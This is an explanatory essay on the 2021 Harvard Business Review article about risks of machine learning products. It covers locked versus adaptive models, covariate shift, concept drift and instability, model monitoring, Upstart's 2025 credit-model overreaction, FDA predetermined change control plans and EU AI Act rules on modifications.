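# "When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails" (Harvard Business Review, 2021): managing the risks of machine learning products

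## The article and the medical research behind it

*When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* is a guide for executives to the risks of products and services built on machine learning. Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen, Theodoros Evgeniou and Sara Gerke published it in the January–February 2021 issue of *Harvard Business Review*. They apply lessons from their research on medical software regulation to business in general. This account of the article is based on published summaries and the authors' related papers.

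The four came from two fields, decision science and health law. A 2019 announcement from the business school INSEAD, *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, lists their posts at the time. Babic and Evgeniou taught decision sciences at INSEAD. Cohen was faculty director of Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, biotechnology and bioethics, and Gerke was a research fellow there. Decision science is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and it helps explain why a prediction that was reliable last year may no longer be. Health law covers who must approve a product before sale, on what evidence, and who is liable when it fails and injures someone. Babic also has a law degree from Harvard, practised at two American firms, and is now an associate professor of data science, law and philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, according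 to INSEAD's *Boris Babic* profile.

### Locked and adaptive models

A machine learning model is a program that gets its rule for turning inputs into predictions or decisions from data. In an ordinary lending program, a programmer writes the rule, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their income. To build a machine learning model, a developer collects records of thousands of past loans, including each borrower's income, debts and repayment history, and runs a procedure that searches for the rule whose predictions best match what happened. The result may be a formula containing a handful of numbers or millions. Often nobody can explain the rule in plain words, and its accuracy on future borrowers depends on how closely they resemble the past ones.

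Once the developer has a rule, the model can stay fixed or keep learning. The usual definitions of these two types come from *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that reviews medical devices, issued in April 2019. A locked model gives the same output each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. The agency's examples of locked models range from look-up tables to complex classifiers. The maker can still retrain a locked model by hand and release a new version.

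An adaptive model keeps changing after release as it processes new data. The FDA divides this process into learning, when new cases are used to determine how the algorithm's behaviour should change, and updating, when the changed version goes into use. An adaptive model could mark a scan as healthy in March and the same scan as suspicious in June. Adaptation is useful to makers because it can fit the model to one hospital's patients or one doctor's way of working, or make it more accurate as cases accumulate.

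### The update problem

After finding an adaptive model safe and effective, a regulator must decide whether the maker may sell only the version it reviewed or also later versions that have learned from new data. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) call this the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. Drugs and ordinary medical devices rarely raise it, because they do not update themselves after approval.

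*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020), a follow-up paper by the same four authors, explains that makers have good reason to leave a mediocre model alone if approval covers only the reviewed version. Another review takes money and effort. Proposing an update also amounts to admitting a deficiency in the product already on sale, and the FDA may then refuse or delay the update. If approval extends to later versions, the regulator is vouching for software it has never examined. Up to 2020, the FDA had authorised only locked machine learning devices, accepting the first problem to avoid the second.

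In 2019 the FDA proposed a compromise. A maker could submit, with its first application, a plan of the changes it expected to make (a predetermined change control plan), and could then make those changes without applying again. It would monitor how the device performed in real use and report to the agency periodically. The FDA offered the proposal for discussion only, said that it was not even draft guidance, and warned that the full scheme might require new powers from Congress.

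Babic and colleagues argued that neither the distinction between locked and adaptive models nor the FDA's handling of it addresses the central risks. In their view, those risks come from structural features of prediction: the mix of cases changes (covariate shift), the relation between inputs and outcomes changes (concept drift), or the model gives very different outputs for nearly identical cases (instability). Locking removes the risk that the model itself will change, but these problems can occur without such a change. A locked model for reading scans keeps applying the same rule after the hospital begins serving an older population, and a model can already be unstable when the regulator approves it.

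The authors concluded from this that regulators should ask whether a model is reliable on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. They also wanted regulators to put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans for future changes to the algorithm. According to INSEAD, they suggested that machine learning systems might one day monitor each other.

The authors' disagreement with the FDA is partly about emphasis, since the agency's proposal did ask makers to track real-world performance. But the proposal is about modifications to software, and the reporting it describes mainly accompanies updates made under an approved plan. There is much less in it about a model that stays the same while the hospital using it changes. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, a 2021 paper from outside the authors' group, also argues that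 locked algorithms are not inherently safer, and adds that they could do more harm than adaptive ones if their training data are out of date. Even so, regulators have mostly stayed with locking. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, which covers 2015 to 2025, the Chinese and Japanese agencies still tend to approve locked versions, which gives certainty about what is on the market but slows improvements.

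The *Science* paper is a three-page essay that argues from how predictive models work. It gives a reason to expect trouble from locked models but does not estimate how often that trouble occurs. Babic and colleagues declared that all four contributed equally to the analysis and drafting, so the legal and statistical parts of the argument belong to the whole group.

### What the article tells firms to do

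The fullest public summary of the 2021 article comes from Monitaur, a company that sells tools for governing AI. The summary, *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* (2021), opens with the article's warning that "accidents or unlawful decisions can occur even without negligence on anyone's part". In law, negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A model that is right in 98 cases out of 100 is still wrong in two, and a careful developer cannot know in advance which two. Likewise, a lender can turn down one ethnic group more often than another although nobody at the firm intended it or skipped a check. An executive who asks only whether the staff did their jobs properly will therefore miss some of the harm the firm may have to answer for.

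Monitaur lists four responses. Firms should treat machine learning systems as living entities. They should have policies on which models may evolve, and by how much. They should make sure their systems are fair, safe and effective before regulation requires it. They should also set internal standards and a process for certifying models before use.

According to another summary, *Understanding how machine learning works* by the journalist Andrea Davoust, the article explains how a model's results depend on the choice of data and on how the data relate to the environment where the model operates. One example concerns images of skin lesions that take no account of skin colour or of how common cancer is in minority groups. Davoust also mentions a discussion of legal liability and says that the article weighs locking as one option among several. The summaries differ over the intended audience.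 *When machine learning goes off the rails* (2021), a notice on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, presents the article as advice for health care leaders, while Monitaur, whose customers are companies of all kinds, stresses that the article draws general lessons from medical examples.

The advice is in slight tension with the *Science* paper, which argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks. A policy on which models may evolve starts from that distinction. The two are compatible if the policy is only one part of the firm's risk management and the firm monitors its locked models as closely as its adaptive ones.

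### From medicine to other businesses

INSEAD had argued for applying the medical lessons to other industries before the article appeared. When it announced the *Science* paper in 2019, the school said the lessons were relevant to any business that develops products or services with machine learning, and named the automotive, insurance, financial and energy industries. It added that executives had a lot to learn from how regulators think about these risks.

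INSEAD described no failure in any of those industries, so the claim rests on its reasoning, which is good as far as the risks are concerned. An insurer's pricing model, like a model that reads mammograms, learns its rule from past cases and becomes less accurate when new cases stop resembling them. Some businesses may be at greater risk than hospitals, because people who commit fraud study the model that catches them and change their behaviour to get past it.

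The approach to managing risks is harder to carry over, because the authors had been writing about medicine, which has institutions that many firms lack. A medical device maker typically faces an outside reviewer, has to state what the device is for, and must by law report certain harms.

The FDA examines many medical devices before sale, asks for more evidence where the risk is greater, and can refuse to allow the sale. Some low-risk devices are exempt, and some software that supports doctors' decisions is not legally a device. In American business, the closest equivalent to this review is probably the supervision of banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued jointly in April to replace guidance from 2011, describes validation as generally taking place before a model's first use. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning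 criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. Those experts can be the bank's own employees, however, and the guidance is not enforceable. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. As part of the same change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

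European law goes further on paper. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses of AI. But for most high-risk uses, including these, the provider does the assessment itself through a procedure called "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The rules were postponed in 2026 and will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

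Of the article's recommendations, internal certification loses the most when applied outside medicine. A device maker cannot overrule the FDA to meet a launch date, whereas an internal reviewer usually answers to people who want the launch. Internal certification may be little more than paperwork unless the firm creates the missing independence itself, by giving someone outside the development team the power to stop a release.

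The lesson about intended use is easier to apply outside medicine. The FDA sorts medical software into four risk categories according to how much weight the output carries in a medical decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that uses skin images to manage the healing of scars could not move on to diagnosing melanoma under its original change plan, even if the images looked much the same. The same reasoning applies in a bank, because an accuracy figure is meaningful only for a given use and a given group of people. A firm can write down what a model is for and treat any other use as a new product without a regulator being involved. The Federal Reserve guidance similarly recommends that banks state a model's purpose clearly at the start and do further analysis before extending it to new uses.

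American law also requires medical device makers, importers and the facilities that use the devices to report deaths and serious injuries. Makers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. The reports go into a public database, so companies can in principle learn from one another's failures. An American firm whose model prices insurance or ranks job applicants has no general duty of this kind, so it will mostly learn from its own mistakes.

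How much it is missing is less clear, because the medical reporting system works poorly for machine learning. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues matched 823 devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73 percent did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Nearly 91 percent were classed as "malfunction", a category that suits a broken part but not a model whose patients have gradually changed. A company that copied this form would collect the wrong information. It would do better to record the model's version, inputs and output, and what happened afterwards.

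The *Science* paper's central argument is that a locked model can go wrong without changing, so somebody has to keep checking results after release. The 2021 article adds that careful people can still cause harm. These points follow from how models get their rules, and they hold with or without a regulator. But the appeal to a firm of acting ahead of regulation depends partly on regulation arriving, and a European lender that took this advice in early 2021 will have waited almost seven years for the high-risk rules.

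Gerke and colleagues argue that a regulator should judge a model together with the people, incentives and procedures around it (the system view), but they concede that the FDA cannot do this because it approves products and does not regulate the practice of medicine. A business may be better placed to take this view. For example, a bank that builds its own credit model also trains the loan officers, sets their bonuses and decides when they may overrule the score, and it can change any of these without asking anyone's permission.

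## Finding out how a deployed model can fail

A firm that checks a model after release has to know which records to examine, because the risks named in the *Science* paper (covariate shift, concept drift and instability) show up in different ones. Some of these risks can be seen within days, while others hardly show up at all.

A fixed model can fail when the world changes because it relies on signals that went along with the outcome in the past and doesn't check whether they still do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how this happened to Google's flu model. In 2008 Google researchers noticed that searches about flu tracked the illness in a region, and their model was accurate at first. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. The company released few details, but people seem to have changed how they searched, partly because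 Google had changed its own product.

### Covariate shift, concept drift and instability

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as income and type of job, and Y for the outcome, such as default. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and it is the product of two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome given the inputs, which the model is trained to estimate. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X).

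The literature does not define concept drift consistently. In the discussion section of their 2025 study of device reports, Babic and colleagues first define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, then as a change in the relationship between them. The joint distribution changes even when only the distribution of inputs does, so under the first definition every covariate shift would also be concept drift. The second, narrower definition is more useful to a firm because it separates problems that are visible in the inputs from those that are not.

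An expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator also uses the narrower definition. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's view and adds "target drift", a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome. Since P(Y) follows from the other two distributions, it can change only if at least one of them does. A lender that sees its default rate rise can therefore infer that at least one has changed, but can't tell which from the rate alone.

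Babic and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a hypothetical glucose monitor whose makers train it on obese younger men at high risk of diabetes, then sell it to older men who are also at high risk but not obese. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the inputs look very different. Their example of concept drift is a triage tool that moves from general admissions to managing the queue for intensive care, or from New York to California. The move to California produces concept drift if patients with the same recorded characteristics fare differently in the two states. The mix of patients also differs. By some measures, the most common chronic conditions among adults are high cholesterol and hypertension in New York, and obesity and heart disease in California, but that difference alone is not concept drift.

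Real cases of drift can be hard to classify. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening model that began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the model itself had not changed. They call this covariate drift because the update changed the pixels' brightness. But the same pixel values may now correspond to different tissue, in which case P(Y | X) has changed too.

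Instability needs no change in the world. A stable model satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for any two cases x and x′, where f is the model's output, d measures how different the cases are, and L is a fixed number. Computer scientists call this the Lipschitz property. Suppose a lender decides that an extra $1,000 of income should move the predicted risk of default by at most 0.1 percentage points. If two applicants differ only by that $1,000 and the model gives them 4% and 9%, the model has broken the limit. An unstable model has no such bound, or only one with an L so large that it protects nobody. The test suits scores better than decisions, because any cut-off between approval and refusal gives opposite answers to people just either side of it.

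Somebody also has to decide what counts as a small difference. Babic and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer device that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so wrongly flags harmless moles far more often in paler patients. Two people who are alike in every medically relevant way can then get different diagnoses. Their photographs may differ a good deal as images, so the instability appears only if d leaves out skin colour.

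### A lending example

A hypothetical lender shows how the first two failures differ. Its salaried applicants default at a rate of 4% and its self-employed applicants at 10%. The model correctly predicts 4% for the salaried but only 6% for the self-employed, perhaps because the training data included few of them. At release, 90% of applicants are salaried, so the model predicts an overall default rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6% = 4.2%. The actual rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%. On 1,000 loans, that means 46 defaults instead of the predicted 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

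| Situation | Salaried / self-employed | Actual default rates | Model predicts overall | Actual overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90 / 10 | 4% and 10% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Covariate shift | 50 / 50 | 4% and 10% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Concept drift | 90 / 10 | 8% and 20% | 4.2% | 9.2% |

In the covariate shift, the lender starts to attract freelancers and the mix becomes even. Nobody has become a worse risk, but the model was always wrong about the self-employed, and the new mix makes that mistake expensive. A model that predicted 4% and 10% would have correctly forecast 7.0%, so covariate shift does damage where a model was already weak.

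In the concept drift example, a recession doubles the default rate in both groups while the mix of the two groups stays the same. Even a model that was accurate for both groups at release would then predict an overall default rate of 4.6%, when the actual rate is 9.2%.

A lender that monitors its inputs will catch the covariate shift, since the share of self-employed applicants has risen from 10% to 50%. It will miss the concept drift, because the applicants look the same as before. Input monitoring can also raise false alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an input that is pure noise. A statistical test will detect a change in its distribution even if the model performs as well as before. Similarly, the lender with the correct model would get an alarm about self-employed applicants even though the shift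 had caused no errors.

### How much models decay

The broadest evidence comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, air travel and finance. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and compared its error after a random amount of time with its error at the start. They left out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome and models that were poor to begin with. Even so, quality declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

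That figure covers everything from mild decline to collapse, so it is a better guide to how common ageing is than to how severe it is. The patterns of decline are more useful. One neural network predicted well for a year before its errors escalated, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data. Their results show that some models tolerate change much better than others, but the absence of sudden jumps in the outcome does not rule out a slow change in how the outcome relates to the inputs.

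Ordinary testing may even favour models that deteriorate badly over time, because developers commonly test on data from the same period as the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026), which compares neural networks across three collections of dated data, finds that the features that raise accuracy within the training period are the first to degrade afterwards. Networks that reuse general features learned elsewhere start out less accurate and decline more steadily.

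Performance can decline steeply in fraud detection. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows models over four successive periods using the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of fraud the model catches. Scores fell by 24% to 30%, with the model that was never retrained dropping from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions did better but also declined. Part of the fall may reflect fraud becoming rarer, which would lower the share of alerts that are correct.

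Rarer outcomes also explain much of the decline in the performance of a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally. The model scores more than five million veterans on their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original formula to 27.8 million observations from 2016 to 2021. Among the highest-scoring tenth of veterans, the share who had the predicted outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

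Over the same years, the share of veterans who entered hospital or died also fell by about a fifth, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model still identified roughly 48% of these veterans, so it had hardly become worse at picking out those at risk. It kept flagging about 550,000 people a year because its threshold was a fixed share of the population, even though fewer people were at risk. Kolla and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities had become unreliable for the highest-risk groups, but they did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

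A manager could easily have missed all this. The model classified 89.9% of veterans correctly at both the start and the end of the period. The agency also tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, and in Kolla and colleagues' version of that measure, the share went only from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who received the care, the proportion of false alarms rose from 61% to 69%.

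Measures of ranking can also stay high while a model's predictions become less accurate. The most common is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to one who does not. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tests a model of severe tooth loss, fitted to American survey data from 2016, on later surveys. By 2024 the AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the model was predicting about 27% more cases than occurred. The AUC would also change little in the invented lender's recession, because self-employed applicants are still the riskier group after both default rates double.

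Old training data does not by itself ruin a model. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that Hong Kong researchers each trained on one year of patient records, from 2008 to 2017, and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data reached an AUC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data, and the model trained on 2013 data did best. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a hospital that relies on the predicted probability of death would need to check those probabilities separately.

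Car loans provide a clear example of concept drift. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, followed 296,388 American loans between 2000 and 2025 and estimated the chance that each would fall behind, default, or end without default. They re-estimated the model as new data came in. They estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased the risk of default by 16% in 2006, but by only 3% after 2020.

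A lender using the pre-pandemic estimates would have overstated defaults in 2020 and 2021 by a quarter. Government payments and postponed instalments helped borrowers through the pandemic, but the estimates remain unstable after Fritsch and Prescott control for postponed payments, and a different mix of borrowers does not explain most of the instability. A lender that relied on the old estimates would have been too cautious and might have turned away people who would have repaid.

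### Upstart's credit model in 2025

Upstart, an American company whose models approve and price loans for banks and investors, tries to correct for this kind of change. It publishes an index of how much the economy is raising defaults on its loans, separate from the risk of individual borrowers. On 3 November 2026 the index stood at 1.53, meaning defaults were 53% above the long-run average (Upstart, 2026). The doubled default rates in the lending example would correspond to an index of 2.0. Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu recalled on the company's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, that almost every type of borrower went from outperforming in mid-2021 to underperforming a year later.

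In 2025 the correction overshot. Upstart launched a new version, Model 22, in May and raised its revenue forecast that month and again in August, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI Related Securities Suit* (2026). Over the summer the index rose by almost 0.2 points, and the model approved fewer people and charged higher rates. The share of applications that turned into loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, while applications were at a three-year high. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that lending for the quarter was $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and that the shares opened 14.8% lower the next morning.

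Upstart's executives partly conceded that the model had misread the economy. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Dave Girouard says the system behaved exactly as designed, and later that it was "maybe overresponsive in this particular case". Gu attributed part of the reaction to sampling and measurement error, because even Upstart's large body of repayment records is a small sample of the whole economy. Gu said new methods had cut that error by about half. One analyst called the company's explanation confusing. In April 2026 an investor sued, making the unproven allegation that Upstart had concealed the model's tendency to overreact.

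Of the three failures, instability is the closest match for this case, though not a neat one. A small movement in a noisy signal could have given an applicant a worse answer in August than the same application would have received in June. Concept drift fits less well because in concept drift, a model fails to react to a real change, whereas Upstart's model reacted to a change that was partly noise. The people around the model did not correct it either, and Girouard told analysts that the company does not overrule the model.

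### What a manager would see, and how late

Covariate shift is visible earliest. A lender can see a new mix of applicants in its records within days, months before the first extra default. But this works only if the records include the input that changed. A hospital that tracks only its patients' ages won't detect a scanner's software update, and may notice a problem only when the recall rate jumps.

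Concept drift can be seen once outcomes are known. The veterans' model predicts 90 days ahead, so its errors take at least three months to appear. Errors in predicting loan defaults take longer to appear. Upstart says defaults come three to five months after the first missed payment, and that loans made before conditions worsen will typically default more than it predicted. By then, a lender will have made several more months of loans on the old assumptions. Missed payments give an earlier warning, so Upstart models them instead of waiting for defaults.

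The speed of the change also affects how easy it is to notice. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes sudden drift, for example after a new regulation, from slow drift that follows long economic cycles. Sudden drift produces a visible break in the figures. With slow drift, according to *dashi* (2026), a paper on software for detecting such shifts, performance may decline unnoticed until somebody next revises the model.

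The overall figure doesn't show why results have worsened. Rotalinti and colleagues note that accuracy can fall because of a change in the inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in the relation between them. Breaking the results down by group helps identify the cause. In the lending example, salaried applicants still default at 4% after the covariate shift, but at 8% after the concept drift.

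Instability may never appear in routine reports, because if a model scores some applicants too high and similar ones too low, the errors can cancel out in the average. A manager is most likely to learn of it from a customer who has compared results with someone in nearly the same position, possibly years after release. Finding it sooner requires deliberately comparing pairs of similar cases.

Excessive caution is the hardest error for a lender to confirm, because the lender has no repayment record for the loans it refused. Upstart could see its conversion rate fall as it happened, but not how many of the people it turned away would have repaid. The loans it did make were performing well, so its loan book showed no sign of trouble.

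## Choosing between a locked model and one that keeps learning

Once a firm knows how its model can fail, it has to decide how often to change it. It can lock the model and leave it unchanged, periodically replace the locked model with a retrained version, or let the model learn continuously from new cases. The 2021 article recommends a policy on which models may evolve, which means making this choice for each model.

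### What speaks for each choice

With a locked model, customers get the version the firm tested. If someone complains about a decision, the firm can enter the same details again and get the same result, which makes an error easier to trace. The drawback is that the model becomes outdated. In medicine, cost is one reason makers lock their models anyway. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write that the expense and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers in Europe to sell a static model. One of them works for the device maker Philips, but Gerke and colleagues described a similar incentive in America in 2020.

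Updating a locked model periodically keeps the main benefit of locking, because staff can test each version before release and customers use that same version until the next update. The model is still somewhat out of date for most of the time between updates, and every new version can bring new faults.

A model that learns continuously can adapt to changes without waiting for a scheduled update. How quickly it adapts depends on how soon outcomes are known. An online shop can see within minutes whether a customer clicked on a recommendation, so its model can adjust the same day. A lender waits months to see defaults, so a credit model that updated itself every night would still be learning from old loans. Continuous learning also means that the firm uses versions of the model that nobody has tested.

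Another danger is that the model learns from data it has influenced. Suppose a hospital's model correctly identifies 1,000 patients a year with a 30% risk of suddenly getting worse, and nurses keep a close watch on anyone whose risk is above 20%. The extra care prevents two thirds of the emergencies, so the hospital records 100 instead of 300. A model that learns from those records will estimate similar patients' risk at 10%, though their risk without the extra care is still 30%. The nurses will then stop watching them closely, and emergencies will go back up to 300.

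Retraining once a year could cause the same error, but someone would have a chance to spot it before release. The hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients got extra care and accounting for that when it retrains. A lender has a harder problem because it gets no repayment records from people it refuses. It could approve a small random sample of them and accept the losses in order to learn who repays.

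### How often to update

An invented example shows how a firm might time its updates. A model loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy a month, each lost point costs the firm $20,000 a month, and each reviewed update costs $60,000 and restores the lost accuracy. If the firm updates every T months, the model has lost 0.5T points by the end of a cycle and 0.25T on average. Ageing therefore costs 0.25T × $20,000 = $5,000T a month. Spread over the cycle, the update costs $60,000/T a month, so the total is

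monthly cost = 5,000T + 60,000/T

| Months between updates | Cost of ageing | Cost of updates | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| 6 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 12 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 |

The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, at T² = 12, or about three and a half months. Updating every month costs as much overall as updating once a year. The firm doesn't need precise figures, because the total changes little around the minimum. The price of a review matters more. If it rose to $240,000, the best interval would be about seven months and the lowest total would double to about $69,000 a month. So when reviews are expensive, even a firm that calculates correctly will keep older models in use for longer.

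The calculation assumes that accuracy declines slowly and steadily, so it fails when accuracy drops suddenly. Suppose a recession takes ten points off the model's accuracy one month after an update. The firm then loses $200,000 a month, or $400,000 if it waits two more months for the next scheduled update. That is more than six times the price of an early update. Even an early update may not help much if the firm has recorded few outcomes under the new conditions.

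Updating on a fixed schedule also fails when an update is bad. An update that lowers accuracy by four points and goes unnoticed for three months costs $240,000, four times the price of the review. A firm that updates on a schedule therefore also needs a rule for when to update early and a stored earlier version that it can restore.

### Change plans in American medicine

The FDA's predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make the changes listed in it without a new application for each one, began as a proposal. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's current advice, which is not binding, is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

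A plan has three parts. The first is a description of modifications, where the maker lists the changes it intends to make. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that these should be specific, limited and verifiable, such as better accuracy for a defined group of patients. The maker also states how often updates may occur, whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether they will apply at all sites or only some. The second part is a modification protocol, where the maker explains which events will trigger retraining and how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update. The third is an impact assessment, where the maker assesses how the changes could affect the device's safety and effectiveness.

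A plan can therefore include automatic updates, but only within limits. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses. A plan is attractive mainly because it makes updates cheaper. If it cut the invented firm's cost per update from $60,000 to $15,000, the best interval between updates would fall to less than two months and the lowest total cost would halve to about $17,000 a month.

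Fibresolve, a program that reads chest CT scans, has already been updated under such a plan. It helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out). When these are missing, the program uses the first version.

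*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The research team included employees of the system's maker. The first version detected 34 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and the second detected 37. False alarms among the other 217 fell from 29 to 26. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

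Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original minimum standards of detecting more than 30% of cases and correctly clearing more than 80% of other patients. Testing also had to show that it was less than ten percentage points worse than the first version on each measure. The plan did not require an improvement, so the test is better at stopping bad updates than at showing that an update is good. The fixed minimum matters because each update in a series could be slightly worse than the previous version and still pass the comparison.

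The update also did little to keep the model from going out of date. The developers trained the second version on the same group of patients as the first, and the test cases date from 2005 to 2018. The comparison shows that the new method works about as well as the old one on those patients, but not how well either version would work on patients in 2026.

Few makers have such plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found them for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that for 72% of these 43 devices the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed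 opportunity, but could not identify the reasons for it. One reason may be that the FDA did not issue final guidance until December 2024. In radiology, 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans were cleared in 2025, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026).

### Planning or monitoring

In 2019, Babic and colleagues advised planning less for future changes and monitoring more. The best argument for this is that a maker can plan only for changes it has thought of, and Freyer and colleagues add that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee which changes they will need. According to INSEAD, Babic and colleagues warned that small unrecognised updates or new types of data can cause "large and costly mistakes". Fibresolve's plan let its maker add lung capacity to the model, but a comparison on old scans won't show that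 a hospital's patients have changed. The 751 devices without plans can also become less accurate over time.

The radiology review further supports the article's position. In the public summaries of the 34 devices, it found neither continuous monitoring nor defined levels of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans, which are not public, may contain both, but a hospital choosing between two devices can consult only the summaries.

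A plan lets a maker repair a device as soon as monitoring shows it getting worse, if the plan lists that repair. Without a plan, the maker may need a new application to fix the device, and until the FDA decides, it must either keep selling the weaker version or withdraw it. A plan also commits the maker to a test before it knows the result, so it cannot choose a more flattering test afterwards.

For most firms outside medicine, monitoring is the better investment. A retailer doesn't need a regulator's permission to retrain its sales forecast, so it wouldn't get the main benefit of a plan. Committing to a test is still worthwhile and takes little effort, since a firm can write down before retraining which results would stop the release.

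### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

European law also exempts planned changes, but often with less outside control. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Point 23 of the EU AI Act's Article 3, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 3*, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. A change of intended purpose also counts. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

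Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission, changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. In the United States, the FDA has to agree to the plan for future changes. A European provider of credit-scoring or hiring software assesses its own product, so it also approves its own list of future changes, and Article 43(4) does not specify how detailed the list must be. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A vague description would exempt more later changes, if the authorities accepted it.

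It can be unclear whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr imagines a retailer that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, which has the side effect of slightly shifting the tool's performance between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

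Another of Schnurr's examples reveals a gap in both the American and the European approach. In a hospital, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now means something different, so the ward system may sound its alarms at the wrong times even though nobody has changed it. Both makers may have followed the rules. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem because it can see both systems.

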